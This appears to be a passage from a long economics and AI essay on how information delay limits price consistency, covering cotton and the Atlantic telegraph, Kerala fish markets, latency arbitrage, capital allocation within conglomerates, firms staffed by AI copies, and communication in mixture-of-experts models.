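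The model assumes that traders avoid risk. A trader who cared only about average profit would act on any expected gain above the trading cost, but gaps would still open, because a trader with ten-day-old news doesn't know what has happened since, and the price typically moves 6.3% in that time. Delay therefore matters even to a system that is indifferent to risk.

### Cotton prices and the Atlantic telegraph

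Until July 1866, commercial news crossed the Atlantic by steamship. On 28 July, after nearly ten years of failed attempts, engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable, and news of prices began to arrive within about a day. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) uses this change to measure how delay affected the cotton trade. Steinwender collected daily prices for the same grade of cotton in New York and Liverpool, along with exports, freight costs and the age of the latest news. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it. Nobody could have known when the cable would start working, so merchants could not have timed other changes to match it.

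The cable cut the average age of the news from 10.03 working days to 1.31. The average gap between the two prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 pence a pound to 1.65, and its variance fell by 93%. In the simple model, the variance of the price movement is proportional to the delay, so the cable should have reduced it by 87%, close to the observed 93%. The average gap fell less as a percentage of the price, from about 16% of the average New York price to 14%, because cotton also became cheaper. Steinwender measured the gap in pence because merchants paid most transport costs by weight, and she reports that her results also hold for percentage differences.

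Her data also include a gap that an outsider with a private cable could have exploited. At the end of September 1865, demand from cotton mills and a corrected estimate of stocks raised the Liverpool price from 21.5 to 24 pence within two days. The ship that reached New York on 2 October still carried prices from 23 September. News of the increase arrived only on 9 October, when the New York price jumped and merchants exported unusually large quantities. For more than a week, anyone in New York who knew the Liverpool price could have bought cotton from sellers who had not heard about the increase.

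Other changes in the economy could not easily explain this pattern. Before the cable, the New York price followed the Liverpool price in the latest ship's news, while the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York yet knew, made no difference. After the cable, the New York price followed the telegraphed price, and the news that a ship would have brought no longer mattered. Bad weather and broken cables sometimes delayed the news, and each extra day of delay went with an increase of about 23% in the variance of the price gap. When Steinwender also allowed for the general difference between the two years, this fell to about 15%, and the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. These delays therefore support her explanation, but the comparison of the two years is stronger evidence.

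The merchants reacted less strongly to ten-day-old prices than to day-old ones, as they should if old news is a poorer guide to what cotton will fetch on arrival. They still had to forecast their selling price after the cable was laid, because the ships were no faster. But their forecasts improved, and average daily exports rose by 37%. Exports also became much more variable, because merchants could follow changes in demand more closely. Steinwender estimated that the cable was worth 8% of the value of the cotton exported each year, mostly because cotton now arrived when the mills needed it.

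Trading costs limited how far the prices could converge. In May 1866, the threat of war between Austria and Prussia lowered the Liverpool price so much that exporting cotton there became unprofitable. When nobody ships cotton, the price gap can move freely within bounds set by transport costs. Economists call these bounds commodity points, and faster messages can't change them.

### Fish prices and mobile phones

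On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara, a beach market in the Indian state of Kerala, found no buyers and threw their sardines into the sea. At two other markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish. The fishermen could have learned this only by sailing there, and the markets closed too early for a boat to visit more than one. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, calculated that a boat going to Badagara that day gave up as much as 3,400 rupees of profit, while the fuel to reach a neighbouring market cost about 205.

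Phone companies extended mobile coverage along this coast to one region in January 1997, the next in July 1998 and the last in May 2000. The signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, so fishermen could ring buyers in several markets before choosing where to land. Jensen surveyed fishing boats at 15 markets every week for almost five years. He also put satellite positioning devices and fuel gauges on two boats to estimate the cost of sailing between markets in different conditions. On a calm day, for example, carrying 300 kilograms of sardines for 30 kilometres took fuel worth 450 rupees, or 1.5 rupees a kilogram. A larger price difference between two markets that far apart violated the law of one price.

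The next table gives the percentage of cases in which two markets in the same region violated the law.

| Region | Before phones | Phones in region 1 | Phones in regions 1 and 2 | Phones in all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 57 | 55 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 8 |

In each region, violations hardly changed until phones arrived, then nearly disappeared. It is hard to think of another cause that would have reached each region at the same time as phones. The share of boats that could not sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. About a third of fishermen began selling outside their local market, which none had done before.

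Phones might have narrowed the price gaps in other ways, such as by helping buyers fix prices. Jensen found no sign of this in interviews but could not test it directly. Instead, he used data from the years before phones to estimate how the price in each market depended on the amount of fish, then predicted the new prices from the landings after phones arrived. The predicted gaps shrank almost as much as the real ones, so the movement of fish between markets could explain most of the change.

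It is less certain how far the result applies elsewhere. Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the region in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews with people throughout the fish trade. In *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), they find no reason to reject Jensen's conclusion about prices, but they call northern Kerala a special case because its coastline and credit arrangements left fishers free to sell at different markets. In other places, a fisherman who has borrowed from a buyer may have to sell to that buyer even if he learns by phone that others pay more. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* also questions whether fish markets in the late 1990s are a guide to vegetable markets in Burkina Faso. But Parker, Ramdas and Savva, in *Is IT Enough?*, cite research that found a similar effect in Niger, where differences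 between grain prices fell permanently after mobile phones arrived.

### Races between high-speed traders

Fishermen with phones could make money from a gap for a whole morning, but on modern stock exchanges a gap may last a few millionths of a second. When the price of a contract on American shares changes in Chicago, related prices around the world are briefly out of date, and trading firms race to buy or sell at the old prices before anyone can withdraw them. Traders call this latency arbitrage. To win these races, firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space for their computers next to the exchange's.

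Ordinary trading records show only who won a race to trade, because a failed attempt leaves the list of open offers unchanged. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including requests that arrived too late. They found an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, for each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel one or two kilometres in glass fibre. These races accounted for about 22% of trading in the shares.

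The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of the races had lost money a second later. But Aquilina and colleagues, extrapolating from the London data, estimated that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Ordinary investors bear part of the cost, because firms that offer to buy and sell shares have to charge enough to cover their losses when faster traders use their outdated prices. The charge is about £50 for every £1 million traded.

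Faster links have made these gaps very short, but being first is still profitable. An exchange usually handles requests one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment, the firm whose request comes first gets the profit. The simple model misses this because it assumes that prices move smoothly, which implies almost no movement within ten microseconds. Real prices jump when news arrives, and a jump can exceed the trading cost however fast the network is. If all the firms halve their reaction times, the old price lasts half as long, but one firm still trades at it first.

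*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, proposes changing the rules of the exchange instead, so that it collects orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and processes them together at a single price. A firm that was a few microseconds faster would then rarely gain anything, and firms would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

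The same remedy could work for offices in Frankfurt and Singapore. If they accepted orders continuously, an outsider with a slightly faster link could always reach one office before news from the other did. If they collected orders for 100 milliseconds and exchanged them before setting a single price, the 50-millisecond delay between them would no longer give the outsider an opening. Customers would wait a little longer for each trade. A spread-out system can therefore protect itself by acting less often, even if it can't send messages faster than its opponents.

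### Gaps that everyone could see

A gap can stay open even after newspapers report it, so slow news is not the only obstacle to closing it. In March 2000 the American technology company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its maker of handheld computers, to the public and kept the rest, which it planned to pass on to its own shareholders. Techdirt's *The market smiles on Palm* noted at the time that Palm was worth about twice as much as its parent. At that ratio, if 3Com was worth $100, its 95% of Palm was worth $190. The share prices therefore implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $90, even though shareholders cannot lose more than the price of their shares.

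*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) studied this and similar cases from 1998 to 2000. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com shares, whose owners would later receive Palm shares, and sell Palm shares now. Traders who owned no Palm shares had to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them, but Palm shares were expensive or impossible to borrow. Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, let traders bet on a fall without borrowing the share. The paper compared option prices with share prices and found that selling short cost too much to leave an exploitable profit. Palm's price was still wrong in the sense that identical assets had different prices. In the simple model, the trading cost c was larger than the gap, and faster news would not have changed that.

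There may also be too few people able to trade on a gap. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that the traders who close gaps are a small number of specialists who mostly invest other people's money. They need capital and usually take risks, although textbooks assume they do neither. Suppose a fund has $10 million from its clients and bets all of it on a gap closing. If the gap first widens by ten percentage points, the fund loses $1 million. Its clients see the loss but may not understand the trade, and they withdraw half of what remains. The fund then has to reverse part of its bet by selling the cheap asset and buying back the expensive one, which widens the gap further. So traders may do least to correct prices when those prices are furthest from the right level.

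Financial economists still teach this explanation, as Franzoni does in *Limits of Arbitrage* (2026). But *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes investors with little capital who get around the limits by spending heavily to investigate overvalued companies and then publishing convincing evidence. They can profit even when short selling is severely restricted, because other shareholders who believe the evidence sell too. So an outsider who can easily show others that a gap exists may not need enough money to close it alone.

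These limits do not all apply inside a single AI system. If the Frankfurt and Singapore offices have one owner, that owner can order one to send computing hours to the other without borrowing anything or reassuring any clients. A system that controls its parts can close gaps that a market would leave open. But it faces less outside pressure to close them, because the obstacles that stop traders from correcting a market would also stop them from exploiting the system. Outsiders also have no way to trade on many of the inconsistent decisions made inside an organization.

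### Consistent prices without a single agent

By the end of Jensen's survey, an outsider could have made very little from price differences between the fish markets. Jensen noted that a planner who knew all the catches might still have done better. A boat from market A might sail to a market near B, and later the same morning a boat from B might sail to a market near A. The planner could have sent each boat to the closer of the two markets. By Jensen's fuel estimates, replacing two 30-kilometre trips with two 15-kilometre trips would save about 450 rupees. If the two catches were the same size, each market would get as much fish as before and prices would stay the same, so nobody could detect the wasted fuel from the prices alone.

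The fish markets were therefore hard to exploit, but they did not behave as a single, fully informed decision maker would have, and they had no common goal. After phones arrived, average daily profits rose by 184 rupees for boats with phones and 97 rupees for boats without. Consumers paid about 4% less on average, but people who used to wait for the days when fish was almost free may have lost out. A single agent would need some way to weigh these gains and losses against each other, whereas each fisherman only had to find the best price for his own catch.

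## Inconsistent decisions inside firms, and whether AI copies would avoid them

Traders close price gaps in a market, but inside a firm they usually have nothing to trade. Suppose a company's Frankfurt division has no money left for a project that would return 12% a year, while its Singapore division spends its budget on one that returns 4%. The company would gain by moving the money to Frankfurt, but only a manager with authority over both divisions can do that. An outsider who knew both figures could not profit from them, because nobody outside the company can buy Singapore's budget and sell it to Frankfurt.

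Some writers on AI argue that a firm staffed by copies of one AI system would resolve inconsistencies between its decisions far better than people do. Whether they are right depends on why firms leave these inconsistencies unresolved.

### Why one firm does not do everything

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate an economy. Inside a firm, workers change departments because a manager orders it, not because relative prices have changed. Coase answered that using prices has a cost, since buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. If they need a service for a long time, they often cannot say in advance exactly what they will want. An employment contract avoids much of this trouble because it lets the employer settle the details later, within agreed limits.

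Organization saves these costs, but Coase thought that as a firm grows, each extra transaction becomes harder to organize and managers increasingly fail to put resources where they are worth most. A firm therefore grows only until organizing one more transaction costs as much as using the market or leaving the job to another firm, which is why one big firm doesn't run the whole economy. He expected organizing costs and managers' mistakes to increase when a firm's activities are spread over more places, differ more from one another, or involve prices that are more likely to change.

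On this account, some waste inside firms is normal. Suppose arranging a delivery through the market costs $5 in searching and paperwork. A firm that arranges the delivery itself and wastes $2 is still better off, and no outside supplier can remove that waste by offering a better deal.

Competition also acts on a firm's total result, not on each of its decisions. A company with an excellent product might earn $10 million a year when it could have earned $11 million with better budgeting. A rival with perfect budgeting but a worse product earns $6 million and poses no threat. To profit from the missing million, an outsider would generally have to buy the company and reorganize it. Scharfstein and Stein recount in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) that acquirers did this in the 1980s to many conglomerates, which are firms that own several unrelated businesses. Of the 165 conglomerates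 from 1979 that Scharfstein studied in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998), only 53 were still independent conglomerates by 1994. Poor budgeting may not have been the reason in every case, and even if it was, the correction took up to 15 years, whereas the stock-market races in London ended within microseconds.

### How money moves between divisions

A firm with several divisions has what economists call an internal capital market. Headquarters collects the cash that the divisions earn and decides how much each may invest. If this works well, the firm practices internal arbitrage by moving money to the division that can use it best, whichever one earned it.

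Owen Lamont used the 1986 fall in oil prices to study such a market in *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997). Oil companies suddenly had less cash, but this did not make their other businesses less promising. Lamont found that the companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses significantly compared with the typical firm in the same industries. The cuts fell mainly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. This suggests that a division's investment depends on events elsewhere in the company, although cutting a subsidy may also correct an earlier mistake.

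Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed Lamont's explanation that the companies were short of cash and could not easily borrow. Schnure found that most had plenty of cash and that few behaved as if a shortage was holding them back.

*An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) used a much larger sample, about 3,000 American firms from 1980 to 1992. It compared each firm's largest and smallest divisions, measuring investment and cash flow as percentages of a division's assets. In firms with at least five divisions, a ten-point increase in the other divisions' cash flow was associated with a 0.44-point increase in the smallest division's investment. The same increase in the smallest division's own cash flow was associated with an increase of only 0.21 points, and that association could have been due to chance. The largest division's investment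 followed its own cash flow and hardly responded to the other divisions' cash flow.

A single well-informed decision maker would also pool the cash, so these figures do not show that the money was wasted. More worryingly, Shin and Stulz found no sign that firms gave more to the smallest division when its industry had good prospects. They suggest that each division's share of the budget changes little, and that when cash is short, headquarters cuts every budget by a similar proportion instead of working out which projects are worth keeping. The pattern was stronger among large firms with above-average debt, which have more reason to rely on their own cash.

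### Lobbying for a larger budget

A chief executive may also misallocate money knowingly. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, each division manager divides their time between productive work and improving their job prospects elsewhere, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. A manager with better prospects can demand more to stay. Managers of weak divisions have more reason to spend time on their prospects, because an hour of productive work achieves less there.

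The best division of a budget between two divisions satisfies

θ₁ k′(I₁) = θ₂ k′(I₂)

where I₁ and I₂ are the amounts they receive, θ₁ and θ₂ measure their productivity, and k′ is the extra output from the last dollar invested. This is the balance that Omohundro described between the heart and the lungs. Suppose a firm has $100 million to invest. With I million dollars, the weak division earns √I million and the strong one earns 2√I million. The best split is $20 million for the weak division and $80 million for the strong one, which brings in about $22.4 million.

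If the weak division gets $30 million instead, its earnings rise by about $1 million, but the firm's total earnings fall by about $150,000. Suppose each manager gets a personal benefit, such as status, equal to 5% of the earnings they are responsible for. The larger budget is then worth about $50,000 to the manager of the weak division, but it costs the chief executive, who is responsible for both divisions, only about $7,500. Investors would prefer to pay the manager $50,000 in cash. The chief executive would rather spend that cash on other things, such as extra travel, and so gives the manager the larger budget instead.

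The model therefore depends on two conflicts of interest, between division managers and the chief executive and between the chief executive and investors. It predicts that strong divisions will subsidize weak ones, especially when the divisions differ greatly and the chief executive has little reason to care about the company's value. The data on the 165 conglomerates fit this prediction. Their manufacturing divisions in industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent firms in those industries, while divisions in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The effect was stronger where top managers owned little of the company.

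### One discount rate for unlike projects

Firms can also misallocate money without any conflict of interest. To compare projects, managers convert future income into a present value using a discount rate, which should be higher for riskier projects. An income of $1 a year forever is worth $10 at a rate of 10% and $12.50 at 8%. If a company uses 8% for every project because its main business is safe, it will overvalue that income by 25% when it comes from a risky project that should be discounted at 10%.

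In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011) cite surveys in which most firms reported using a single rate. (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital, the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require.) To test whether this affects real decisions, they examined about 23,000 yearly records of divisions outside their firms' main business, from 1987 to 2007. They measured each division's risk by how strongly share prices in its industry move with the overall stock market.

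Divisions that were riskier than the main business invested more, even after Krüger and colleagues allowed for differences in growth prospects, size and cash flow. A typical difference in risk, which implies a discount rate about 1.4 percentage points too low, was associated with extra investment of about 0.6% of the division's assets a year, roughly a tenth of the average rate. The effect was weaker in later years, in relatively large divisions and where the chief executive owned more of the company. This makes sense if managers take more care when mistakes are expensive or when they know more about finance.

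Outsiders can exploit this mistake when a firm buys another company, because the firm's internal valuation affects the price it pays. When the buyer came from a less risky industry than the company it was buying, the buyer's shares did worse after the announcement, by about 0.8% of its market value, or about $16 million per deal. A seller who knew how safe companies value risky businesses could look for such a buyer.

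### Distance from headquarters

Distance from headquarters affected how much American companies invested in their factories, even though telephones had long connected the two. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between headquarters and factories. Investment at the affected factories rose by 8% to 9%, and their productivity rose by 1.3% to 1.4%. Local economic growth could lead to both a new route and more investment, but the results held when Giroud controlled for local conditions and when he counted only routes that opened for other reasons, such as an airline merger.

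An earlier version, *Soft Information and Investment*, attributes the effect to what managers can learn only by visiting. The effect was stronger where headquarters staff had less time to spare. The speed of messages was therefore not the obstacle, since a report could reach headquarters instantly but left out things managers would have noticed on a visit.

### Whether conglomerates really waste capital

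Economists disagree about how much of this evidence shows bad decisions. Most early studies compared divisions of conglomerates with independent firms in the same industry. Scharfstein and Stein report Judith Chevalier's objection that the two groups may differ in ways researchers cannot observe. For example, a conglomerate might own the less promising businesses in an industry and be right to invest less in them. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered by following the same divisions before and after they left a conglomerate. A division's investment responded much less to its industry's prospects before it left.

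On the other side, Krüger and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Maksimovic and Phillips in which conglomerates' investment reflected differences in productivity between divisions, as it should if headquarters allocates money well. Giroud and Mueller's *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* later used the airline routes to test this more directly. It found that when a plant became easier to reach, headquarters moved money and workers to it from other plants, especially those that were less productive, far away or outside the main business. The firm's overall productivity rose. In firms that had no trouble raising money, the other plants were unaffected.

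I think the two sides are partly describing different situations.

Headquarters can improve on fixed budgets when it learns something new about a plant, as it did when travel became easier. It does worse when managers have reasons to mislead it, or when it applies one rule to businesses that need different ones.

### How delay grows with size

Even honest reports take time to combine. In 1993 Roy Radner, who had worked on team decisions with Marschak, modelled an organization as a group of processors that add up reports. A processor can be a person or a machine, and it can add one number to its running total in each step. With N reports and P processors, the fastest arrangement takes about

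N/P + log₂ P

steps. If there are 1,000 reports and 100 processors, each processor first adds up ten reports, which takes ten steps. The processors then combine their totals in pairs, so that the 100 totals become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. That takes seven more steps, for a total of 17. A single processor would need 1,000. But extra processors soon stop helping, and 500 of them need 11 steps, as do 1,000.

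Growth adds delay even if the organization hires in proportion. With 100,000 reports and 10,000 processors, each processor still adds up ten reports, but combining the totals now takes 14 steps instead of seven. Timothy Van Zandt, who worked with Radner on these models, pointed out that when organizations' surroundings keep changing, larger ones therefore decide on older information. Suppose each office's need for computing time drifts at random, with a standard deviation of one hour per step. A 17-step-old figure is typically wrong by about 4.1 hours, and a 24-step-old one by about 4.9. An office that acts on its own current figure avoids this error but does not know what the other offices need.

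In this example, an organization 100 times as large has errors only a fifth larger, so delay alone is a weak limit on size. However, the model understates the difficulty of running a large organization, because it assumes that information can be combined without losing anything that matters, which is true of adding up a thousand numbers but not of summarizing a thousand descriptions of different customers.

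Faster processors shorten every step. Seventeen steps take more than two weeks at a day each, but about a third of a second at 20 milliseconds each. At that speed, the distance between sites starts to matter. If Frankfurt and Singapore each combine their own reports first, only the final total has to cross the 50-millisecond link between them. If the processors pair up without regard to location, all seven rounds of combining may have to use that link, which roughly doubles the delay.

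### The case for AI copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one AI system would remove most of the costs that keep firms small. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. Dai argued that coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, mainly because people want different things and so hide information, monitor one another and pass up deals that would benefit both sides. These costs would almost disappear if every worker in a company were an AI that served the chief executive's aims. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

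Suppose Frankfurt can supply an hour of computing time at a cost of $1, and Singapore has a use for it worth $2. If they are separate firms, Frankfurt may charge $3 because other customers will pay that much. Singapore then won't buy the hour, and a gain of $1 is lost. Frankfurt could offer Singapore a special price, but every customer would claim that an hour was worth little to them in order to get the same deal. Copies with the same goal could ask each other what an hour was worth and believe the answer.

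The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes several more advantages in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A company could train one excellent engineer or manager and copy it thousands of times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central AI could send out specialized copies and later absorb what they had learned. The copies could also exchange the lists of numbers their neural networks use internally, without first turning them into words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", although he gives his overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

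Patel does not think that one firm must therefore take over everything. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grows too large may plan efficiently for conditions that no longer exist. He also expects the conflict between shareholders and managers to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. In terms of Scharfstein and Stein's model, copying could end the lobbying by division managers but leave investors with less control over top management.

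In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and nobody can gather it all in one mind. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and by letting headquarters process more of it. In a simple version of this, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

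Their model compares an economy in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which N local managers own them. Headquarters can keep track of only K of the N managers' assets. Let λ be the number of times more that a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters coordinates the assets, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated return on that effort that the manager could get alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

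λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 managers, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can keep track of ten of them, central ownership is sure to be better if coordination multiplies the return on effort by about 12. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds.

This result depends on managers working harder when they own more, so it applies best to an economy that still contains people or firms with separate interests. Copies that share a goal would not need ownership to motivate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons to leave some decisions to local AI systems, including communication delays, which are several minutes between Earth and Mars, and rare situations with little data. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

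### Costs that copying leaves

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Dai that copies with the same values would still know different things. In Shah's experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might be impractical even if all of them wanted it to succeed.

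Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson: a company could run each division almost as a separate firm, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases in which coordination would help. The company would then be at least as efficient as separate firms, and sometimes more efficient. Shah objected that divisions of one company no longer have to compete with outside firms, but he guessed that this effect was small. He ended up more convinced that conflicts of interest do more harm than the other problems. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had also said that people with identical values can still coordinate poorly.

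Dai's answer is a good reason to expect large companies of AI copies, but not that they will behave like one fully informed decision maker. Divisions that rarely consult each other will miss some gains that only someone with all their information could find. Such a company may still be jointly optimal if the effort of finding those gains would outweigh them.

Copying removes the need to train each worker separately. It can also remove conflicts of interest, but not if one copy is told to maximize Frankfurt's sales and the other to maximize Singapore's. The copies also need some way to check that they still share a goal, as Ngo argued in his exchange with Dai.

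Copying an AI manager also copies its mistakes. If the original uses a single discount rate for every project, a thousand copies will all overvalue risky projects in the same way. In a company of people, someone in the risky division might notice the mistake. But once anyone finds it in the AI managers, the company can correct every copy at once, whereas the habit seems to have faded over decades among human managers.

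Bandwidth, the amount of information a system can move and absorb in a given time, also remains limited. Suppose a million copies each write 50 tokens a second, and a central copy can read 10,000 tokens a second. Reading everything would take 5,000 central copies, which would then have to combine what they had read, as in Radner's model. Summaries reduce the work, but they may omit details another copy needs, just as factory reports omitted what managers learned by visiting. Patel himself suggests in a footnote that some limit on communication may be useful, because it forces the sender to work out what matters.

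Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences. After a month with different customers, the Frankfurt and Singapore copies may give different answers to the same question, even though neither has changed its goal. The company can make them consistent again by sharing what they have learned, but they immediately start to diverge again. Specialization makes this worse, because a copy becomes more useful by learning things the others don't know. Distance also makes it worse, because a copy may solve a problem again instead of waiting for a distant copy's answer, like Wentworth's friend who checked Netflix again, and some of the solutions will conflict.

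Better communication does not necessarily favour a single large organization. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by making distant activities easier to manage, but he noted that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of managing. The same applies to AI systems that can exchange information quickly and exactly, since separate AI firms could use the same methods to find partners, negotiate contracts and check that partners kept them. If both costs fell close to zero, it would make little difference whether the parts belonged to one firm or many, because either arrangement could respond to news almost as a unit.

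Signal delay would still limit the size of such a unit, as it does for the minds in Sandberg's calculations. If its decisions can wait an hour for a signal to cross it, the unit could span about seven times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

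## One neural network spread over many chips

The largest language models do not fit on a single chip, so the chips that hold one model have to exchange data for every token it writes. The parts of one neural network depend on each other much more closely than copies of an AI system do, because no part can write an answer alone. Copies work separately, even if they start out identical.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

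A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens, then processes the token in a sub-network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many such sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Router Drift Control* (2026) sets out the calculation for a token x:

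1. The router gives every expert a score.
2. It picks the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts those k scores into shares that add up to 1. The share g_i of expert i is e^z_i divided by the sum of e^z over the chosen experts, where z is an expert's score.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs E_i(x) in proportion to their shares:

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

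Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing. The formula for the scores varies among real models.

This lets a model have far more parameters, the numbers it learns in training, than it uses for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. Each of its 61 layers has one expert that processes every token and 384 others, six of which process any given token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, with 16 of 896 experts chosen at a time.

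### Traffic between the chips

Engineers divide the experts among the chips, so a token on one chip often needs an expert on another. According to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026), in each layer the chips send their tokens to the chosen experts, the experts process them, and the results return to the chips the tokens came from. Each layer therefore needs two exchanges in which any chip may have to send data to any other.

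V4-Pro represents a token as 7,168 numbers in each layer. Sending them to an expert takes one byte per number and returning the result takes two, for a total of 21,504 bytes per expert. With six experts in each of 61 layers, a single token can require up to 7.9 megabytes of traffic. The actual traffic is usually lower. If two of the chosen experts are on the same device, existing systems send the token there only once, as *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains.

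Kimi K3 has experts in 92 of its 93 layers, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. It halves the data for each expert by first shortening the token's list to 3,584 numbers, a figure from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Its traffic is still up to 15.8 megabytes per token if it uses the same number formats as V4-Pro, because it uses more experts and layers than that model.

Delay is a bigger obstacle than data volume to spreading such a model over long distances. V4-Pro's 61 layers need 122 exchanges per token, and each must wait for the one before. If the experts were 1,000 km away, signal delay alone would add 0.61 seconds to every token, about 30 times the 20 milliseconds a token might otherwise take. Between Frankfurt and Singapore, it would add 6.1 seconds.

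Even within a data centre, exchanging data between chips takes a lot of time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, before any optimization, these exchanges took about 20% of training time for an earlier DeepSeek model when a fast link joined all 64 chips, and 40–60% when the data had to cross between machines. DeepSeek hides much of this time by splitting the experts into groups and computing with one group while data for the next is on its way. This made V4 run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use.

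### Why experts are not subagents

An expert receives a list of numbers for one token, returns another list and keeps no memory of the token. It has no control over which tokens it receives or how much its result contributes to the output, so the experts don't work like a committee of specialists, despite their name. In V4's first three layers, a fixed formula assigns the experts based only on the token's identity.

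Engineers train the router and the experts together to reduce one loss, a number that measures how badly the whole model predicts the next token. DeepSeek adds a small penalty for relying too heavily on a few experts within one text, but this penalty also applies to the layer as a whole. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives a simple case with two experts, each accurate on a different half of the possible inputs and poor on the other. If each is accurate enough on its own half, a router that sends every input to the right expert combines them into a single prediction rule with smaller errors than any fixed average of the two.

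An expert's behaviour fits some utility function, as any behaviour does, but that function would predict nothing beyond what the expert's parameters and input already determine.

However, some recent evidence shows that experts do specialize. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) found that most experts in an image model mainly handled one or two classes of image, while one or two experts handled many classes. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites an analysis of the language model OLMoE in which some experts focused on particular abilities or kinds of training text.

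Experts can also specialize in behaviour that matters for safety. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) retrained only the experts it identified as critical to safety and got the best results with about 10–15% of those in each layer. Retraining fewer left the model less safe, while retraining more hurt its general performance and made it refuse too many harmless requests. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can then remove. The method finds the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text, copies them and weakens the originals, so that further training concentrates the knowledge in the copies.

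These experiments locate knowledge and habits in particular experts, but they do not find goals there. An expert can hold knowledge that the network loses when that expert is removed, and still have no goals of its own.

DeepSeek's later training of V4 comes closer to merging real subagents. It trained separate, complete models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own measure of success, and then trained one model to imitate them all. The imitation loss penalizes the final model for favouring text to which its teachers assign low probability. If several teachers score the same text and their weights are fixed, the best imitation is their logarithmic pool, the compromise that Lee and colleagues studied. Training can therefore combine models with different goals without bargaining. The final model might still act like one specialist when writing code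 and like another when following instructions, and separate tests of each skill would not reveal a conflict between the two.

### Different answers to the same question

Even a network with one set of parameters can answer the same question in different ways. Companies often deliberately have a model pick randomly among likely tokens. Answers can vary even with that setting off, because servers process many people's requests together in a batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this batching as a main reason answers vary.

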